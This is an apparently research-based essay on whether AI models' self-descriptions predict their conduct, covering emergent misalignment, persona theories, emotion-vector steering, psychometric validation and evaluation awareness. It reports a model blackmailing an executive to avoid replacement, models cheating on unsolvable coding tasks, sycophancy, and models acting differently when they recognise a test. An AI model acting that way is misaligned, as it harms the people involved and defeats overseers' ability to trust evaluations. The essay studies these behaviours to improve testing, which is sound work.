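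The insecure-code result seems to contradict that of Bozoukov and colleagues, whose model described its code as insecure, probably because the questions differed. Bozoukov and colleagues asked about code, while the descriptions in the later study covered topics such as stereotypes and gender roles. A model may describe a narrow habit correctly but its wider conduct incorrectly, just as people's attitudes predict an act better when the question is about that act.

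In another test, each model saw one of its own answers beside an alternative, with one of the two harmful and the other harmless. The model trained on financial advice picked 99 per cent of its harmful answers as its own but did no better than chance with its harmless ones. The insecure-code model picked 97 per cent of its harmless answers and only 14 per cent of its harmful ones. The first model tended to pick the harmful answer and the second the harmless one, so neither seems to have recognised its own writing.

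What a model says about itself can also change without its behavior changing. Han and colleagues, whose questionnaires had mostly failed to predict what models did, also used prompts to give models an agreeable personality. They then tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had received the prompt. In a typical result, a rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the prompt by about 52 (*e*³·⁹⁵), while the same rise in sycophantic behavior multiplied them by only 1.03. Prompts asking for self-control changed what models said about themselves but not how much risk they took in a card game.

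Training against flattery may have masked the effect of the agreeable prompts, but fine-tuning has had a similar result. When Weckauff and colleagues trained models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice, the models gave themselves higher misalignment ratings than models trained only on the bad advice did, but gave harmful answers about equally often. Together with the models that behave badly and describe themselves as good, this result resembles the double dissociations that neuropsychologists look for in patients.

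The tracks are not completely separate, however. Tagade and Zhou (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a model on the self-descriptions of misaligned models could make it misaligned too. Training a model to describe itself differently can therefore change its conduct, even if prompting it to be agreeable does not.

### The persona hypothesis

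The *persona selection model*, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah published in 2026, offers an explanation of why training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful advice on other subjects. On this account, a language model first learns to imitate many characters in order to predict text by millions of writers. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Fine-tuning on insecure code is then evidence that the assistant is a different character.

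Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is 40 times as likely as a well-meaning one to leave a security hole in a piece of code. After one insecure example the odds are 99 to 40, and after two they are 99 to 1,600, which is a 94 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious character would presumably give bad medical advice too. Fine-tuning favours whatever predicts the examples best, so it could have much the same effect without literally performing this calculation.

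This is a common-cause model, in which one character produces both what the model says and what it does. It implies that the spread of a behaviour should depend on what the behaviour suggests about whoever does it. The best evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a model on documents that broke the association between cheating on tasks and being bad. After this training, learning to cheat no longer led to other misconduct. Because a model playing a villain will also talk like a villain, the hypothesis also explains how a model can describe itself correctly without introspecting.

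The models that behave badly and identify with the good system are harder to explain. If defenders of the hypothesis say that these models are playing hypocrites, the hypothesis can fit any combination of words and deeds, because it doesn't yet predict which training produces hypocrites. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the patterns of activity for harmful conduct and for self-assessment were nearly unrelated inside every model. Even when a model's words and deeds agreed, there was no sign of a single internal state behind both.

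Tagade and Zhou suggest instead that fine-tuning on bad examples destabilises the character the model already had. After this training, models gave fragmented accounts of who they were and could recognise their own writing only at about chance level. Training in self-recognition reduced misalignment, and corrupting self-recognition made it worse. This explanation fits the inconsistent models better than it fits the model trained on bad financial advice. A model without a stable character might well say one thing and do another, but the financial-advice model consistently behaved like a villain and described itself as one. The two kinds of fine-tuning may work differently.

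### Changing emotion concepts from the inside

Steering can be more selective than fine-tuning, because the researcher chooses which internal pattern to change. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotions. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, without naming it. To find the pattern for desperation, for example, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the desperation stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was a list of numbers, or *vector*, which they could look for in the model's activity on other text or add to that activity.

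Finding such vectors does not by itself show that the model uses them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced much of the evidence for them using a fixed list of numbers for each word, regardless of context. A story about a desperate man contains many words that tend to occur near "desperate", even if it never uses that word. Sofroniew and colleagues had to intervene on the vectors to show that the model uses them.

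They first had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time over an equally rated one would be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

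In another test, the model ran a company's email and learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. Adding a modest amount of "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model for this test because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted "desperate" strongly and about 70 per cent of the time when they added it.

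These effects did not depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a large amount of "angry" reduced it too, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to bargain with. Adding "loving" made the model more sycophantic.

The steering sometimes changed the model's conduct without changing the tone of its writing. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted "calm", the model cheated and also began using capitals and exclamations. In an example where they added "desperate", it cheated but wrote as evenly as before, with no signs of distress in the text.

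The vectors therefore have a functional role, in that they help produce choices like those of a person with the corresponding emotion. This does not show that the model feels anything, because the experiments measured only what it wrote and did, which could be the same with or without feelings. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so an active vector need not mean that the model itself has the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and did not find convincing evidence of one. They use the term "functional emotions" to leave open whether the model feels anything.

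Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this term claims too much. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they see none of this in Claude, only a concept that affects its output. Their objection is fair for attention and speed. But they also say that changes in the type and likelihood of responses would count as evidence of emotion, and a rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent looks like such a change.

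### When an internal state counts as a representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a more general way to judge such findings. They propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we treat it as a model's representation of what is true:

- *Accuracy*: what we read from the state is mostly correct on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
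- *Coherence*: the state respects logic and survives rewording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state in producing its output, in the way that beliefs guide action.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a method detects truth, because many other properties go together with truth, such as being easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a method for telling true statements from false ones using a model's internal states. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent of the time once they added sentences containing "not", so it had apparently detected something other than truth.

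Testing whether a model uses a representation calls for intervening on it. If a model recommends an umbrella because it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, switching that representation to false should make its advice worse. If the advice stays the same, the representation may be a by-product that doesn't affect the advice.

We can apply similar conditions to the emotion vectors, although they are not beliefs. The vectors reflect negation, since in the later stages of processing the vector for an emotion is almost inactive when a user denies having it. They also work across stories, conversations and code, and steering shows that the model uses them. The patterns that Bozoukov and colleagues found meet the condition of use but not that of uniformity, so calling them a representation of what the model is like would be misleading.

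Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they thought a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal its beliefs. Behaviour is less limited when a model can send emails and run code, but behaviour alone would not have shown why Claude cheated when its text looked calm.

### Whether a good character is easier to learn than a pretence

If a model's tracks generally changed together, it might be safer to train a good character as a whole than to correct faults one at a time. A proposal from 2026 recommends this, with an ideally virtuous agent as the target. One worry is that the model would learn only to seem virtuous. The proposal argues that training should favour real virtue, because training tends to favour simple solutions and pretending is harder. A pretender has to work out both what a virtuous agent would do and when it can safely do something else, and this gets more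 difficult as the number of situations grows.

The difference in simplicity may be very small, though. Victor, the swindler who comforts widows, has to know everything a kind person knows about comfort, and otherwise only has to keep track of the money. If it takes 1,000 units of information to specify what a virtuous agent would do, and 20 more to add "unless nobody is checking", the pretender is only 2 per cent more complicated. If the people or models scoring the training sometimes mistake flattery for kindness, the pretender will also earn higher scores, which could easily outweigh the small difference in simplicity. The comparison with a liar is doubtful too, because a liar has to remember what he has said, while a model can work out afresh in each situation whether anyone is likely to be watching.

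The argument also leaves out a third possibility, that the model learns a set of habits that form neither a virtuous character nor a pretence of one. The model that gave bad legal advice and identified with the good system may not have been deceiving anyone. The same is true of the models that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to behave well in chat, which still misbehaved when they worked on their own. Each habit may have been the simplest way to fit the examples that produced it.

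The proposal calls for training in varied and adversarial situations, which would make such gaps less likely. Emergent alignment is also encouraging, since a model trained on replies to requests about illegal acts also learned something about misinformation. But that evidence comes from single exchanges with a small model. A better test of the claim about simplicity would be to train a model in virtue through conversation alone, then put it in charge of a company's email with no sign that anyone was watching.

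## What a test on one track can establish about the whole

Suppose a company is about to let a language model answer its customers' emails. The company has asked the model a hundred questions about honesty and received excellent answers. Nobody has watched the model deal with a customer who would be better off buying from a rival. A sceptic could argue that the company has learned nothing about whether the model is honest:

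1. Honesty has many tracks.
2. The questions test only one of them.
3. The tracks can vary independently.
4. So the model's answers are no evidence about its honesty as a whole.

Ryle would have accepted the first two premises, and the third is true of at least some models, such as those that gave harmful advice while identifying with a well-behaved system. But the conclusion doesn't follow. If the tracks can vary independently, good answers don't guarantee good conduct, but they may still be evidence of it. Smoke can come from a machine at a concert, but in a kitchen it is good evidence of fire because it rarely has another source there. The sceptic still needs a premise about how often good answers go with bad conduct.

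### How often the tracks separate

Suppose that 100 of 200 systems are honest on every track, and that 95 of these pass a test of stated values, as do 60 of the other 100. Of the 155 that pass, 95 are honest, so a pass raises the probability that a system is honest from 0.50 to 0.61. Of the 45 that fail, only 5 are honest, so a fail lowers it to 0.11. A fail is more informative than a pass because honest systems rarely fail, while most of the others pass.

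The sceptic's third premise matters only insofar as it affects how many of the other systems pass, here 60. If 95 of them passed, a pass would leave the probability at 0.50 and the sceptic would be right. If 20 passed, it would rise to 0.83, and if only 5 did, to 0.95. The tracks can vary independently in all three cases.

The number may also change over time. If developers reward models for saying the right things about themselves, dishonest models will pass more often, and the same questions will become less informative. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In 62 of them, this training made the model describe itself as warmer, more absorbed and more concerned with meaning. The training may also have changed how the models treat people,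 but the comparison covered only their answers to questionnaires.

For some traits, a test on one track establishes almost nothing about another. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things that language models in particular do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, so the objection that questionnaires written for people don't suit models does not apply. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and the answers formed five traits with reliabilities of at least 0.93. Then 151 people used the same five traits to rate a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The models' self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the ratings does not explain this, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

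If both sets of scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.09 means that a model that rates itself above the median has a 53 per cent chance of being above the median in people's ratings, which is little better than a coin toss. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity. That corresponds to a 63 per cent chance, though with 25 models even that could be luck.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result using a different method, turning questionnaire statements into situations that call for a decision. Across 25 models and four traits, self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked in these situations. However, a self-rating may be accurate despite an individual mismatch. A model may accurately rate itself as tending to recommend seeing the other person's side, and still advise against this when the other person's opinion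 is harmful.

### Asking again and testing another track

Suppose one of the 200 systems has passed the test of stated values, and the investigator can give it one more test. If she rewords a question from the first test, nearly all systems that passed once will pass again, say 98 per cent of the honest ones and 95 per cent of the others. A second pass then raises the probability of honesty only from 0.61 to 0.62.

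Alternatively, she could have the system sell a used car with a fault that the buyer would never discover, and see whether it mentions the fault. Suppose that, among systems that passed the first test, 90 per cent of the honest ones would mention the fault and 20 per cent of the others would. A pass would then raise the probability that the system is honest to 0.88. She would need almost fifty passes on reworded versions of the first test to raise it that far, even if every new wording were as informative as the second. In practice, each would probably add less than the one before.

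Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Many comparisons fall between the two.

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 41 models three versions of a questionnaire with no sentences in common: the original wording, a paraphrase, and a version that expressed the same ideas through new examples. Scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84 across versions, compared with 0.27 for different traits, and scores on the original version correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months later. So the models were describing themselves consistently, not just reacting to particular words. But all three versions were questionnaires, so the agreement is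 closer to reliability than to validity. The models that Contreras tested also described themselves consistently, but their descriptions mostly did not match the impressions of people who read their replies.

### Measuring two values on three tracks

Even agreement between different methods can mislead when an investigator measures only one trait. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. They illustrated the need with data Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated their classmates for honesty and courtesy, and the classmates also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test. That test was unreliable, but correcting for this raises the second correlation only to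 about 0.22. The children had probably given high marks for both traits to classmates they liked.

To apply this design to AI systems, an investigator might measure honesty and respect for privacy on three tracks: what the systems say about themselves, what they do in tasks, and what they notice in other people's work. Suppose she finds these correlations across a large group of systems:

| | Says: honesty | Says: privacy | Does: honesty | Does: privacy | Notices: honesty | Notices: privacy |
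|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says: honesty | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Says: privacy | 0.70 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Does: honesty | **0.30** | 0.26 | (0.80) | | | |
| Does: privacy | 0.25 | **0.28** | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| Notices: honesty | **0.22** | 0.18 | **0.55** | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Notices: privacy | 0.17 | **0.20** | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.30 | (0.75) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold compare the same value on different tracks. Campbell and Fiske would ask whether each bold number is:

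- clearly above zero,
- higher than the correlations between different values on different tracks, and
- higher than the correlations between different values on the same track.

They also look for the same pattern of relationships among the traits whichever method measures them, but checking this requires at least three values.

What the systems do and what they notice meet all three conditions. Honesty on one of these tracks correlates at 0.55 with honesty on the other, while different values correlate at 0.20 or less across the two tracks and at 0.35 or less within either track. What the systems say meets the first two conditions only narrowly and fails the third. Stated honesty correlates at 0.30 with honest conduct but at 0.70 with stated respect for privacy.

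The questionnaire seems mostly to measure how well a system speaks of itself in general. A system's answers about honesty predict its honest conduct at 0.30, but its answers about privacy predict that conduct almost as well, at 0.26. Someone who had measured only honesty would have missed this and might have taken the 0.30 as a modest success for the questionnaire.

Other results are much better. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the three conditions to models playing assigned characters, with three ways of measuring each trait. Of 360 tests, 99 per cent met the first condition, 79 per cent the second and 71 per cent the third, and 68 per cent met all three. Results were best for respectfulness and worst for intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. The results suggest that the design can detect agreement where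 it exists, but the models had a character description to follow under all three measures. A model without such a description may be less consistent.

Low agreement is harder to interpret. Campbell and Fiske point out that one or both methods may be poor, or that the trait may not be "a functional unity", in which case responses depend on the particular test. An investigator could decide between these explanations by using two methods on each track, such as a questionnaire and an interview for what a system says, and a sales task and a coding task for what it does. If the methods agree within each track but not across tracks, the tracks are probably statistically separable. If the questionnaire and the interview disagree, there is already a problem within the verbal track.

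The second of these seems to have happened with Contreras's models. The models rated statements about themselves on some questions and chose what they would do in a described situation on others. Their rankings on the two kinds of question were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. By contrast, people and AI judges agreed fairly well about the models' behaviour, at 0.51.

But the result depends on who judges the behaviour. On responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), the models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. An investigator who relied on AI judges would have concluded that the models knew themselves rather well. With only 25 models, the difference might be chance, but the models and the AI judges may also have learned the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like. If so, they are less independent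 than they look, like the children who rated both honesty and courtesy.

Researchers who use the design usually treat differences between methods as contamination. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these differences are often worth studying. Its example compares students' interest, enjoyment and achievement across mathematics and four sciences, where the difference between physics and biology is clearly not measurement error. The same is true of differences between tracks. If a system's words and deeds still differ after the investigator has corrected for unreliability, that difference is part of what she wanted to know.

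### What connects the tracks

Correlations show how well one track predicts another in the group tested. Whether the prediction holds elsewhere depends on why the tracks are correlated.

If the tracks share a cause, as in the common-cause model, a result on one track is evidence about the cause and so about the other tracks. Suppose that a perfectly reliable questionnaire correlates at 0.8 with a system's underlying honesty, that the system's conduct correlates with that honesty at 0.5, and that nothing else connects the questionnaire to conduct. The questionnaire will then correlate with conduct at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Adding questions will not raise this correlation, because the questionnaire is already perfectly reliable.

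A shared cause can make good statements a sign of worse behavior. In the tests of social bias by Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, firmer promises to avoid bias were correlated with more stereotyped pairings. Someone who knew about this pattern could still learn from the answers by treating a firm promise as a sign of more stereotyping.

If the tracks influence one another, as in the network model, a test may itself produce the agreement it measures. This seems to have happened with sycophancy in the same study, where the models' answers matched their conduct only within a single conversation. Moving the questions to a separate conversation changed the answers fairly little, but the models' conduct then bore no relation to their conduct in the shared conversation. The answers therefore predicted conduct only in conversations that began with the questions. When Kocielnik and colleagues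 combined all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clear positive link between answers and conduct across conversations.

The third possibility is that the tracks jointly define the disposition, so that being honest means being honest on every track. Suppose there are four independent tracks and half of all systems are honest on each. Then one system in 16 is honest on all four. A perfect test of one track raises that probability to one in eight if the system passes and lowers it to zero if it fails. So the sceptic's conclusion is false even when the tracks are independent. A pass is no evidence about the other three tracks, but it is evidence about the whole disposition because it rules out one way of lacking it.

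A fail matters less if honesty on three of the four tracks is enough. The probability that the system is honest then starts at 5 in 16, rises to 1 in 2 after a pass, and falls to 1 in 8 after a fail. But if honesty also requires right feeling, even a system whose conduct is perfect might only be controlling itself, as a continent person does.

### The case for testing behaviour first

A test of conduct can be broader than the sceptic supposes. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should observe how models behave in varied situations before looking inside them. They give the example of fish that use electric fields to find their way in the dark. Biologists had mapped how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. When the biologists watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce signals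 over only a small area. They then tested signals of that kind and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Testing a model in varied situations can also distinguish states that look alike in its internal activity. To *accept* a claim is to treat it as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. A researcher can train a small program, called a probe, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a sentence as true, but the reading might be the same for belief and acceptance. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell them apart by changing the evidence and the stakes, because belief follows the evidence while acceptance also depends on the stakes. Suppose a model plans a sofa delivery over a bridge that it treats as open. If it avoids the bridge when the cargo is a donated kidney, with no new information about the bridge, that is some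 evidence that it had only accepted that the bridge was open.

Friedman and Duede recommend *severe* tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the property being tested. In the example of the 200 systems, if 90 per cent of the honest ones but only 2 per cent of the others would pass a test, passing that test alone would raise the probability that a system is honest from 0.50 to 0.98. Severe tests are probably easier to design for conduct than for speech, because a dishonest system loses nothing by praising honesty but may lose a sale by mentioning a fault. Conduct is also often what matters most. The company with the emails wants to know whether the model will tell its customers the truth, and may not care whether it is tempted to lie.

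They accept that behaviour in one situation may not carry over to another, and consider it an advantage that their approach discourages hasty generalisation. They list four things to vary: a model's training and standing instructions, the request, the tools available, and what has already happened in the conversation. Ten versions of each would give 10,000 combinations, so an investigator who can test only a few hundred needs some idea of what produces the behaviour in order to choose well. Looking inside the model may help. The finding that a "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat, for instance, is a reason to test models on tasks they cannot complete honestly.

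### When the same conduct has different sources

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, agrees that testing behaviour is "indispensable", but holds that it cannot identify the disposition behind the behaviour. Two equations show one reason:

> *x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *c*ₜ)
>
> *a*ₜ = *π*(*x*ₜ, *ĉ*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the system's internal state at step *t*, *c*ₜ is its actual situation, and *ĉ*ₜ is its reading of that situation. *F* determines how the state changes, and the policy *π* determines the action *a*ₜ. Two systems can have the same policy but read situations differently. Zare, following Aristotle, counts reading situations well as part of practical wisdom.

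For example, two bank assistants might both follow the policy of delaying a payment when a customer seems to be the victim of fraud. One recognises how frauds work, while the other reacts to the word "urgent". If every fraud in the test includes that word and no ordinary payment does, the two will behave identically. The second will later delay a legitimate rent payment described as "urgent" and let through a fraud that doesn't use the word.

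This is a good reason to distrust a narrow test, but a weaker objection to testing behaviour in general. The difference stays hidden only if nobody thinks of cases where the two readings diverge, such as calm frauds and urgent rent payments. An investigator who suspected the problem could include those cases, or test the perceptual track directly by asking each assistant to mark the suspicious parts of a message.

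Zare also doubts that present language models have a character for such tests to reveal. Zare argues that character requires an internal condition that affects whether the system can keep working, such as a robot's battery level. It also requires a past that shapes how the system now responds, and a lasting model of itself to which its values belong. Zare admits to not having shown that these conditions are necessary. They may be right for character in Aristotle's sense, but a disposition needs much less. For example, we can test whether a glass is fragile even though its past doesn't matter to it.

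Zare proposes distinguishing a settled disposition from mere compliance by disturbing a system for some time, then stopping and seeing where it ends up. Suppose two sales agents can remember earlier conversations, and both tell the truth in 96 per cent of test conversations. Training made the first honest, while the second is following an instruction to be honest. For a month, simulated customers give high ratings to flattering falsehoods, and both agents begin to flatter. The ratings then stop, and the researchers test both agents with new customers, without a reminder of the instruction. If the first returns to telling the truth 95 per cent of the time and the second only 70 per cent, the first agent's honesty is probably more settled.

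The second agent is an essential control because many systems drift back once a disturbance ends, so recovery in the first agent alone would show little. If both recover equally well, the test has not distinguished them. Zare has not tried the test, and it does not suit every model. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones will recover completely from anything that happened in them, whatever it is like.

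Recovery also doesn't prove virtue, as Zare stresses, because a bad disposition can be as stable as a good one. A swindler may deal honestly while the police are watching and return to swindling when they leave. The shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers would probably also recover from a month of temptation. The test could therefore show that his honest dealing is stable, but not that he cares about honesty.

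### When a system recognises the test

A system may behave differently because it realises that someone is testing it. If a dishonest system tells the truth for this reason, its awareness of the test masks its dishonesty, and its conduct mimics honesty. Conversely, a system that takes a test for a game may tell lies that it would not tell a real customer, much as an honest person bluffs at poker.

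Current models often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article on AI policy, reports that even Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, correctly identified them 80 per cent of the time. Some tests are still useful, because an honest system that recognises a test will usually still tell the truth. A test's value depends on how much recognising it changes the behaviour of systems that are not honest.

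Suppose the dishonest systems recognise the car sale as a test 80 per cent of the time and always mention the fault when they do. When they don't, they mention it 20 per cent of the time, as before. They then pass 84 per cent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84), close to the honest systems' 90 per cent. A system that has passed both the questions and the car sale now has a 63 per cent probability of being honest, instead of 88 per cent.

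Adding more tracks will not help if the system recognises those tests as well. Its good answers, good conduct and careful noticing could all come from recognising that it is being tested, much as popular children received high marks for every virtue. The investigator has to vary how much the situation looks like a test and keep everything else the same. She could run the car sale with an obviously invented buyer and with a convincing one, then compare both with records of real sales. If the system mentions faults equally often in all three, recognising tests probably makes little difference to what it does.
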